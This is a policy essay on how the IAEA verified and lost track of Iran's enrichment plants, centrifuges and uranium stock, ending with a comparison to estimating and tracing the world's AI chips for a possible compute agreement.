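Kalaye Electric was a workshop in Tehran, apparently the company the exiles had called Kala-Electric. In February 2003 Iran acknowledged making centrifuge parts there. It said it had never tested a centrifuge with uranium, at Kalaye or anywhere else, and had developed its machines since 1997 from published sources and computer simulations.

That distinction mattered legally because, under Iran's safeguards agreement, a workshop that makes parts is not a nuclear facility, and Iran had no duty to declare it. A place that separates uranium isotopes is a facility, however small, so Iran's duty to declare the site depended on whether any uranium had been inside.

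Iran at first refused to let inspectors take swipe samples, saying that only states with an Additional Protocol had to allow it. In March 2003 it let them into part of the workshop, but officials said that one building was for storage and that they had no keys to it. Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May. Iran let them take samples in August, after it had altered the premises considerably. It said it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The IAEA's report that August warned that the changes might affect the samples.

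Meanwhile, centrifuge experts working for the IAEA had examined the machines at Natanz. They recognized an early European design and judged that nobody could have got that far without testing it on uranium gas. Iran then changed its story, saying it had decided to build centrifuges in 1985 and had obtained drawings through a foreign intermediary around 1987. It had also bought about 2,000 components abroad. It still denied having used any uranium.

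The August samples from Kalaye contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing Iran had declared. The IAEA presented the results on September 16, four days after the Board had given Iran until the end of October to answer all open questions. In early October Iran told inspectors that it had scrapped the centrifuges from Kalaye, but it was storing them elsewhere in Tehran.

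On October 21 Iran admitted the tests. Between 1999 and 2002 it had run the missing 1.9 kg of hexafluoride through centrifuges at Kalaye and reached an enrichment of 1.2%. That gas contained only about 9 grams of uranium-235, but feeding it into a centrifuge made Kalaye a facility that Iran should have declared.

The samples made Iran's flat denial impossible to sustain, but they did not directly prove those tests, because much of the uranium in the particles was far more enriched than 1.2%. Iran said the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts, and in 2005 the IAEA concluded that the evidence tended to support this for most of them. The samples' effect is hard to separate from that of the Board's deadline, the experts' judgment and the missing gas, which all put pressure on Iran in the same few weeks.

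Inspectors followed up tips from the press that year, with mixed results. They saw nothing linked to enrichment at three locations in an industrial complex in western Tehran. One of two sites they visited near the town of Hashtgerd was mainly an agricultural center. The other, Lashkar Ab'ad, looked like an ordinary laser laboratory in August, but in October Iran admitted that it had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment there and had run experiments on undeclared uranium metal until early 2003.

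By November the IAEA had established that Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12. ElBaradei reported that Iran had followed a policy of concealment until the previous month, but that there was no evidence so far that the undeclared work belonged to a weapons program. This accurately described the IAEA's evidence at the time, but more emerged after Israeli agents stole a large archive of nuclear files from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. According to FDD's *Politics vs. Protocol* (2019), the files show that by 2003 Iran had designed a bomb and planned to make five warheads. FDD campaigned against the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so its interpretation deserves some caution, though the paper reports that American and British intelligence officials consider the files genuine.

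### Two years under the Protocol

On November 10, 2003, Iran accepted the text of an Additional Protocol and suspended its enrichment work. It signed the Protocol in December and promised to act as if it were in force while Iran's parliament considered ratification. Inspectors could now ask for swipe samples under an agreed procedure. Before this, they had argued with Iran for five months about whether its "policy of transparency" covered such samples.

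Iran's parliament never ratified the Additional Protocol, so Iran applied it only voluntarily. In February 2006, after an investigation of more than three years, the IAEA Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Within days, Iran stopped applying the Protocol, which it could do without breaking any treaty.

The IAEA lost the ability to look beyond declared plants. In 2009 it could confirm that Iran was not reprocessing spent fuel at two facilities in Tehran, but it could not confirm this for the rest of the country.

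### A second plant, inside a mountain

On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building another enrichment plant, but gave few details. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they knew about the plant and accused Iran of hiding it. The site was Fordow, about 20 km north of the city of Qom. *New IAEA Report on Iran Raises Suspicions* (2009), a Guardian article, describes the plant as hidden in a mountain.

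Inspectors visited Fordow on October 26 and 27. Iran let them see every part of the plant, take photographs and collect samples. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009), the IAEA's report to its Board that November, describes a plant with room for 16 cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, holding about 3,000 machines in all. Workers had installed the mounting pads, pipes and cables but had not connected them. There were no centrifuges yet, and Iran said it had brought in no uranium. It planned to start the plant in 2011.

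An American official told reporters that Iran had written its letter only because it knew that American intelligence had found the site. Common Dreams (2009), in an article from Inter Press Service, disputes this, arguing that the American agencies did not know why Iran had come forward and suggesting that Iran had become less afraid of an American air attack. Iran had kept quiet about the plant for at least two years, then disclosed it four days before three governments exposed it. This timing makes the official's version more plausible, but it is only indirect evidence.

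### Whether Iran had to report Fordow sooner

In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the newer version of Code 3.1 and going back to the 180-day rule of 1976. It argued that parliament had never ratified the change Iran accepted in 2003. If Iran was right, it did not have to tell the IAEA about Fordow until mid-2010 at the earliest, and its letter about the plant came at least nine months early. Iran presented that letter as voluntary cooperation.

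The legal scholar Dan Joyner offered a broader defense. As Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarizes it, the Subsidiary Arrangements may not be legally binding, in which case a late report under them broke no law.

The IAEA rejected Iran's position from the start. Article 39 of the safeguards agreement sets out how the two sides agree the Subsidiary Arrangements, and the IAEA reads it as barring either side from changing them alone. The IAEA also found no provision for suspending them. Arms Control Wonk (2009) compares Iran to a customer who tries to leave a mobile phone contract early without the company's consent. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, answers the point about ratification by noting that Iran's parliament had not ratified the original 1976 arrangements either, or the changes Iran later accepted as Natanz grew. An exchange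 of letters had been enough each time.

Acton's reply seems decisive against the argument Iran actually made. If the 2003 change needed a vote in parliament, so did the 1976 rule that Iran wanted to return to. Joyner's argument is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on ratification. But accepting it would leave the agreement with no enforceable deadline for declaring new plants. It would also have freed every other state from the rule, and by 2009 all the others with a comprehensive agreement and significant nuclear activities were applying it.

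There was also a dispute over when the project began. Iran said that its atomic energy organization received the site in the second half of 2007 and began building the plant then. That timing helped Iran's case because it put the decision after March 2007. The IAEA considered Iran in breach even on those dates, but an earlier start would have been worse, because Iran itself still accepted the rule at that time.

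Commercial satellite images showed construction at Fordow between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006 onward. Several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. The Federation of American Scientists' *Waiting for Answers on Fordo* adds that the local village's website dated the construction to 2006. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* treats the 2002–2004 digging as part of the project too.

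The images alone can't settle this, because a tunnel looks much the same from above whatever it is for, and Iran said Fordow was one of several shelters its defense authorities had prepared for various organizations. The foreign claims about design work would settle it if correct, so the IAEA asked to see the original drawings and interview the project manager. The lull in construction overlaps with the period when Iran applied the Protocol. The wider inspection rights may have discouraged secret work, but Iran had also suspended most of its enrichment program for much of that time, which would explain the lull just as well.

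In June 2010 the Security Council decided that Iran must apply the newer rule, according to a report circulated by the United Nations (2011). The decision removed any doubt about Iran's duty from then on, though Iran continued to resist applying the rule.

### What 3,000 centrifuges are good for

A senior official familiar with the IAEA's work told The Jerusalem Post that Fordow appeared designed to make about a ton of enriched uranium a year. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr needs roughly 20 to 25 tonnes a year, so Fordow would have to run for at least two decades to fuel it for one year.

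The same output is about right for a bomb. A tonne of uranium enriched to 3.5% contains 35 kg of uranium-235. Enriching that tonne to 90% would yield about 31 kg of uranium, after losses to the waste, which is slightly more than one significant quantity.

A ton a year was probably optimistic for the machines Iran had. Natanz produced 924 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride in just under a year, according to the IAEA's figures, with about 3,900 centrifuges running at the end of that period. At the same rate per machine, Fordow would have made about 740 kg of the gas a year, containing 500 kg of uranium. It would have needed a little under two years to make enough for a bomb, not counting the time for further enrichment, and 40 years or more to make enough for a year's fuel at Bushehr.

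Iran also had a faster route, which was to start from the low-enriched gas made at Natanz. By the end of October 2009, Natanz had made 1,763 kg of this gas, containing about 1,190 kg of uranium. Most of the work of enrichment goes into the first few percent, so using this stock would have saved a great deal of time. About 890 kg of the uranium would have been enough for one significant quantity, and 3,000 centrifuges working at the Natanz rate could have done the remaining enrichment in roughly eleven months. But the stock was under IAEA seals and cameras, and inspectors would very likely have noticed its removal long before the enrichment was complete.

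Starting from natural uranium would have avoided the seals but taken nearly three years. Iran would also have needed a secret supply of hexafluoride, because inspectors were monitoring the plant at Esfahan that made it. A hidden enrichment plant was therefore most dangerous when combined with declared material, which accountancy still covered.

Iran said it built Fordow because it feared an attack on Natanz. It described Fordow as a "contingency enrichment plant" that would keep enrichment going if Natanz were bombed. The fear was reasonable. Strikes in 2025 damaged both sites, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes*. Fear of attack explains why Iran put Fordow inside a mountain, and it may partly explain why Iran kept the plant secret, since declaring it would have revealed its location to an enemy.

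The idea that Fordow was a backup explains its size less well. A backup with 3,000 centrifuges could preserve Iran's skills and bargaining position, but it could not replace Natanz, which was planned for 50,000. Fordow was too small to be a useful source of reactor fuel but well suited to making material for a bomb, although its size does not prove that Iran had decided to make one.

### Who found the plants, and what inspectors added

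| | Natanz | Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier knowledge | American intelligence suspected enrichment from about late 2001 | American, British and French intelligence knew for several years |
| Public disclosure | Exile group, August 2002 | Three governments, September 2009, four days after Iran's letter |
| First uranium | Pilot plant June 2003, main plant February 2007 | Planned for 2011 |
| Time from disclosure to operation | 10 months for the pilot plant, 4½ years for the main plant | At least 15 months, on Iran's schedule |

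Intelligence agencies, not inspectors, noticed both plants, and did so early enough for the IAEA to get inside before either was running. A plant that has not yet received uranium creates no discrepancy in nuclear material accounts and has no uranium particles for inspectors to collect on swipes. Building it still requires excavation, purchases abroad and people who know about it, all of which intelligence agencies are better placed to notice.

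The agencies also chose when to disclose what they knew. Lewis thinks the United States briefed the IAEA on Natanz at the best time to buy incriminating satellite pictures, while the excavations were still visible. The three governments watched Fordow for years before they went public, which let them build a stronger case. During those years, the IAEA reported to its Board on what it could and could not verify in Iran without knowing about a site that three of the Board's members knew about.

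Inspectors contributed far more after Natanz than after Fordow. Natanz led them to older work that had used uranium, so they could weigh cylinders, analyze waste and take swipe samples from a workshop. Construction at Natanz had been legal, but the inspectors documented a series of breaches that no foreign government had laid out in public. At Fordow they confirmed the layout and capacity, and verified that the plant matched the designs that Iran and foreign governments had supplied. They could not establish when Iran had decided to build it or what it was for. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, the Board urged Iran on November 27, 2009, to clear up both points.

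The IAEA also told Iran that the discovery had lowered its confidence that there were no other hidden plants. Iran replied that it had no undeclared facilities in operation or under construction, and that it would report future ones "according to Iran's obligations", which Iran took to mean 180 days before the uranium arrived. On November 6 the IAEA wrote to ask whether Iran had decided to build any other facilities, and its report to the Board ten days later recorded no answer.

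## Counting Iran's centrifuges, and losing count

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council (2015) endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Ordinary safeguards track nuclear material, but under this deal inspectors also counted centrifuges and their parts, which makes it the closest nuclear precedent for an agreement that counts AI chips. Iran ended the counting after about five years, and the IAEA has since concluded that it can never rebuild the missing record.

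### Two supply chains

An enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, and each has its own supply chain. Mines and mills produce uranium ore concentrate, a conversion plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride gas, and centrifuges enrich the gas. The main part of a centrifuge is its rotor, a thin-walled tube that spins at very high speed. Some designs join several short tubes with flexible sections called bellows. Factories shape the tubes from metal in flow-forming machines or wind them from carbon fiber.

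Full safeguards cover the gas and the enriched uranium, but not the ore concentrate, the rotors or the rotor factories. The 2015 deal added all three. The table summarizes the main terms of *Annex I*, the text of Iran's nuclear commitments, as published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS).

| Stage | What Iran agreed to | What inspectors could do | Monitoring period |
|---|---|---|---|
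| Ore concentrate | Send all of it, Iranian or imported, to a declared conversion plant | Verify production and stocks | 25 years |
| Rotor tubes and bellows | Make them only for permitted centrifuges | Number and count each one, and monitor the machines that make them | 20 years |
| Stored centrifuges | Use them only to replace broken ones | Monitor them continuously | 15 years |
| Running centrifuges | Enrich with at most 5,060 of the oldest model, for 10 years | Enter the Natanz plants daily | 15 years |
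| Enriched uranium | Keep at most 300 kg of hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%, for 15 years | Measure enrichment with instruments on the pipes, and use electronic seals | 15 years or longer |

These periods ran from January 16, 2016, so the cap of 5,060 centrifuges would have expired in January 2026 even if everyone had kept to the deal. The rotor count would have continued until 2036. It makes sense for the rotor count to last longer, because once Iran could legally build more centrifuges, other governments would still want to know that all of them were in declared plants.

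Before the deal, Iran held about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. The deal let it keep 300 kg of gas, which contains about 203 kg of uranium. At most 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the limits on enrichment were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb's worth of material.

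A cap on the number of centrifuges does little to limit enrichment if a state can switch to better ones. The deal therefore listed eight models by name and specified which ones Iran could run or test. It also required an agreed procedure for measuring the performance of three of them. AI chips also vary in performance, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents.

### How to account for a rotor

Inspectors can count rotors exactly, as they count a reactor's fuel assemblies. Iran supplied a starting inventory and reported changes, and inspectors could then check the stock with a simple sum:

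rotors that should exist = rotors at the start + rotors made − rotors destroyed

Centrifuges break, so a state could inflate the number destroyed by reporting a working one as scrap and taking it away. Under the deal, the IAEA had to confirm that a machine had failed before Iran removed it, and Iran could take only one spare from storage for each failure. Iran could make new machines of the oldest model only if its spares fell to 500, and then no faster than the old ones were breaking.

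The starting inventory was harder to check because Iran supplied the figures. After Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2006, it made centrifuges for years largely out of inspectors' sight. If it had hidden a thousand rotors before 2016, every later count could still balance, just as North Korea's plutonium accounts could have balanced even though they left out undeclared plutonium.

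### What a secret plant would have needed

Before the deal, Iran could have equipped a hidden plant from its ordinary suppliers. The usual factory could have made an extra batch of rotors, and inspectors had no regular way to notice. Once inspectors were counting at each stage of the declared supply chain, anything taken from it would have left a gap in the accounts. A secret plant would therefore have needed a second, hidden supply chain: ore concentrate, a plant to convert it to gas, metal or carbon fiber for rotors, machines to make the rotors, and a workshop to assemble the centrifuges.

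Some of these goods would have had to come from abroad. Iran agreed to buy nuclear material and equipment through a designated channel, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. For ten years, suppliers needed the Security Council's approval to sell Iran certain nuclear or dual-use goods, after a working group of the deal's members had reviewed the sale. This made suspicious purchases much easier to judge, because a government that noticed a shipment of carbon fiber no longer had to show that it was for centrifuges, only that nobody had approved the sale.

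The need for several hidden supplies raises the chance of discovery quickly. Suppose a secret plant needs five of them, and inspectors or intelligence agencies have a 30% chance of noticing each. If those chances are independent, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The 30% figure is only an illustration, and assuming independence is optimistic, because a state that hid one supply well would probably hide the others well too. Stocks hidden before 2016 would also lower the chance of detection, to about 66% if they covered two of the five needs.

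### Twenty-four days

Inspectors also needed a way into places that Iran had not declared. The deal set out a procedure:

1. The IAEA explained its concern and asked Iran for clarification. This step had no deadline.
2. If the answer did not satisfy the IAEA, it requested access in writing. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on a visit or on some other way to settle the matter.
3. If they failed, the Joint Commission, in which each of the deal's eight parties had a vote, had 7 days to advise on a solution. It could decide by consensus or with five votes.
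4. Iran then had 3 days to carry it out.

The United States, the three European countries and the European Union together had exactly the five votes needed to overrule Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal, the other four would have needed Russia or China to join them.

The deal set a 24-day limit on arguments over access to an undeclared place. The Additional Protocol, which Iran was applying at the same time, provides for access at 24 hours' notice but sets no deadline for resolving such arguments. A 24-day delay would probably not have been long enough to hide a plant's use of uranium, since months of alterations had not cleaned the Kalaye Electric workshop. But in that time a state could easily remove a test stand for rotors or a few computers with bomb calculations on them, without leaving traces that swipe samples could detect.

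### How the count was lost

President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal on May 8, 2018. A year later Iran began to drop its commitments step by step. On February 23, 2021, it dropped the rest and stopped applying the Additional Protocol. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors could no longer count rotors and bellows, track the ore concentrate or check on the stored centrifuges. Some cameras kept recording, but Iran held the recordings. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance and monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed for the deal.

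By May 2025 the IAEA had been without this monitoring for more than four years. It reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and ore concentrate, "which it will not be possible to restore", and repeated this judgment in September.

Even with renewed access, inspectors could not verify how many centrifuge rotors Iran had made since February 2021. They could count every rotor Iran showed them, but they would have no independent total to compare with their count. If Iran showed them 10,000, they could not tell whether it had made 10,000 or 12,000. Factory records might help, but Iran would supply them.

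Ordinary safeguards continued during these four years. In late May 2025 inspectors were still checking which cascades were running at Natanz and Fordow and verifying the enriched uranium. They therefore knew how many centrifuges were in the declared plants, but not how many Iran had elsewhere. Iran International, a Persian-language news outlet based abroad, reported that the Institute for Science and International Security estimated the installed total at about 22,000, including about 14,700 advanced models.

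Even a small error in counting Iran's centrifuges could leave enough of them unaccounted for elsewhere to equip a dangerous plant. At Fordow, two linked cascades with up to 350 of the newer IR-6 centrifuges were producing more than 34 kg of 60% enriched uranium a month from uranium enriched to 20%. One month's output contained about 20 kg of uranium-235, four-fifths of a significant quantity. Those centrifuges were less than 2% of the installed total.

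The count ended because one party left the deal and another then withdrew its permission, not because of a technical flaw. The monitoring was also cheap. The IAEA puts the cost of verifying the deal and applying the Protocol in Iran at €10.4 million a year.

### Old traces and the vote of June 12

The IAEA was also investigating much older work. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at several undeclared sites, and the IAEA had been pressing Iran since 2019 to explain the traces. Western officials suspect they could be evidence of a secret weapons program that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), an Associated Press story.

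Grossi, the IAEA's director general, sent the Board a full assessment on May 31, 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) summarizes the open issues: Iran had not declared nuclear material and related activities at these places, undeclared material might still be in the country, and Iran's cooperation had been limited. On June 12 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material.

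The suspected work was about twenty years old, but the finding still mattered because nobody outside Iran could say where any leftover material had gone. Counting rotors from 2016 onward could not show where it went.

### A declared plant that inspectors cannot find

On the day of the vote, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day. On June 13 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA stopped all its inspections, including the one planned at Isfahan. The United States attacked three facilities on June 22, and the strikes ended two days later. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety.

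Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, including an enrichment plant whose exact location the IAEA does not know. The agency told member states in a report of November 13, 2026, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), that it also did not know the plant's status or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is inside a network of tunnels at Isfahan, which was among the sites targeted in the 2025 attacks. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but inspectors have been unable to confirm this.

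When Iran was building the tunnels two decades ago, it declared them as a possible store for nuclear material in case of military strikes, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2025). The IAEA has confirmed that Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there. In February 2026, the agency reported that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance.

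Foreign governments knew about Natanz and Fordow before Iran told the IAEA what the sites were for. Iran has told the IAEA what the Isfahan plant is for, but inspectors have never seen it. The plant may be an empty hall, or it may hold centrifuges that Iran made after 2021. Without a count of rotors, the IAEA has no good way to estimate how many.

### The missing stock

The IAEA estimates that on June 13, 2025, Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium. Most of it was in the form of hexafluoride gas:

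| Enrichment | Uranium in hexafluoride |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

The 60% material contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. Grossi has said that it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this does not mean Iran has one. By the standard formula for enrichment work, enriching natural uranium to 60% takes more than 97% of the effort needed to reach 90%, so very little work remains.

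Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg. The other 8 kg is an estimate based on Iran's information and the plants' past operation. Those 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The accounts of this material were therefore very good until the day the bombing began. Since then the IAEA has been unable to give the size, composition or location of any of the stock.

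This material is easy to move. As a solid, the hexafluoride would weigh about 650 kg and take up about 130 liters, less than a typical bathtub holds. Iran would have to divide it among many small cylinders to prevent a chain reaction, but trucks could carry them.

Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount of the enriched uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian broadcaster, reports that the IAEA thinks more than 200 kg survived the bombing, in the tunnels and at Natanz. Both are informed guesses, and the second could leave up to 240 kg unaccounted for.

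Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says* notes that rebuilding a full account of the stock will be long and difficult. It should be easier than rebuilding the count of centrifuges, because inspectors have an earlier total to compare with. If Iran showed inspectors cylinders holding about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, most of the doubt about that material would disappear. If it showed them 300 kg and said the rest lay under collapsed tunnels, they would have to dig for it or accept a gap of more than three significant quantities.

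The missing uranium also makes a hidden plant more dangerous than Fordow was in 2009, when Iran's enriched uranium was still under IAEA seals and cameras. By the same standard formula, 350 centrifuges working as well as those at Fordow could turn the 60% material into enough 90% uranium for one bomb in about two weeks. Iran would still have to turn the uranium gas into metal and build the weapon. There is no public evidence that it is doing any of this, but the IAEA cannot currently rule it out.

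### Why Iran refuses, and how the West replies

On July 2, 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked. The IAEA also said Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

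Attempts to restart inspections have failed repeatedly. In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspectors to return. By November inspectors had visited some of the 13 undamaged facilities, but none of the seven damaged ones that had held nuclear material. That month the Board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement the same day. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Araghchi said the resolution had disrupted cooperation.

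The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of indirect US-Iranian talks, and the IAEA stopped its remaining inspections. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Grossi expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026), but by September the two countries were exchanging strikes again. Since the war began, inspectors have returned only to the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, in June and September.

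Iran gives several reasons for refusing. In February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that such safeguards would conflict with its security. In August its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said inspectors could not enter damaged sites until Iran and the IAEA had a protocol for wartime inspections, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. In September a foreign ministry spokesman said any "non-compliance" resulted from the attacks.

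The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling". *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports their joint statement to the Board on November 19, which said that, according to Grossi, no technical reason currently prevents access to the damaged sites, and that inspectors have long been ready to return.

Iran's security argument has some merit. IAEA reports go to member states, including the two that bombed Iran, and the uranium's exact location would help anyone planning another strike. The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation.

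But damage explains only part of Iran's refusal. Iran is also keeping inspectors out of the Tehran research reactor, which the 2025 strikes did not affect. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at an office in Tehran, which would not have required anyone to enter a bombed site, but the agency has still not seen the plans. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is withholding access partly to gain leverage in negotiations.

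On September 9, 2026, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China and Russia, which both have a veto in the Council, voted against. Council action is therefore unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA tried a softer approach in its November report, encouraging Iran to take "incremental steps" toward normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same report said the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

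On December 7, 2026, Eslami said that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran, that the country's leader had not authorized talks, and that Iran's own experts could rebuild the damaged installations (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). Iran still does not apply the newer rule on declaring plants, so the IAEA might learn of another plant only 180 days before uranium arrives there.

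## Counting the world's AI chips

When Iran removed the IAEA's cameras, inspectors lost the only independent count of its centrifuges. AI chips have never had such a count, because no treaty requires one. However, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI, has compiled a rough world total from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's figures to ask how much computing power a country could hide from an international agreement:

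| Owner | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch can name | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

### Twenty million of what

The units that Koopmanschap and Barten call chips are H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Epoch calculates them by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) confirms the unit by putting Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25% of a world total of about 20 million.

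The slip is easy to miss because the number of physical chips was also about 20 million. It matters more in figures for China. In data from January 2026, Epoch AI listed about 3 million chips that Huawei had made or that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers, with a combined capacity of only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Half of the chips were H20s, a model Nvidia weakened to comply with American export rules, and an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5, so one B200 has the same capacity on paper as about 17 H20s. An agreement would need both the number of chips, which is what inspectors count, and their capacity, which is what a compute threshold is based on.

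The total is also out of date, since it stops at the end of 2025. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the whole stock grew at that pace, it roughly doubled to 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it supplies to Google, with a capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the table's total. The calculations below still use 20.2 million, because that total comes with a breakdown by owner.

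### An untraced chip is not a hidden chip

The 15.7 million H100-equivalents belong to seven companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 14.3 million of them at the end of 2025, or 71% of the world's capacity, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had about 850,000, and the AI developer xAI had about 550,000.

"Traced" means that analysts have a fair idea of how much a company bought, not that anyone followed individual chips to these owners. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has said that its largest customers account for about half of its data center sales. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spent on equipment.

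Most of the untraced chips probably have ordinary owners as well. Epoch thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the Nvidia capacity it can't assign to an owner. Government-backed projects to develop domestic AI accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. These owners presumably know what they have, and an agreement could require them to declare it.

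A chip with a known owner can also be hidden, because a sales record does not give its location. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings for only about 15% of the total. A chip's owner may also not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI started a separate count of users in September 2026, which it announced in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

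Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips in China or with other owners. They guess that this would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, and take that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound seems unreliable, because a government could build a secret data center with chips that its own companies had bought openly, which would not be among the missing million.

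Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two corrections that give a sense of how precise the count is. In March 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for one Amazon model from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed more about its volumes. In April, it found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The total leaves out Nvidia's unsold stock and does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped.

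For a free public estimate, Epoch's work is impressive, and Epoch publishes its mistakes. But Epoch estimates only how many chips companies received, and nobody has counted how many they still have.

### Chips smuggled to China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a central estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents that had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's total. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power.

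Epoch estimated the number from both the exporting and importing ends of the trade. For the exporting end, it listed every case it could find in indictments and press investigations. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that capacity.

In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. Epoch estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, but says only half may have reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The gap of about 50,000 is comparable to material unaccounted for in nuclear safeguards.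 Like a gap in a plutonium account, it does not show where anything went, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none of these chips were smuggled.

Epoch then adjusted the list by assuming that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate and that only about 25% of all smuggling has come to light. The second assumption affects the estimate far more, because Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the estimate varies by a factor of eight across that range. The 25% figure is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

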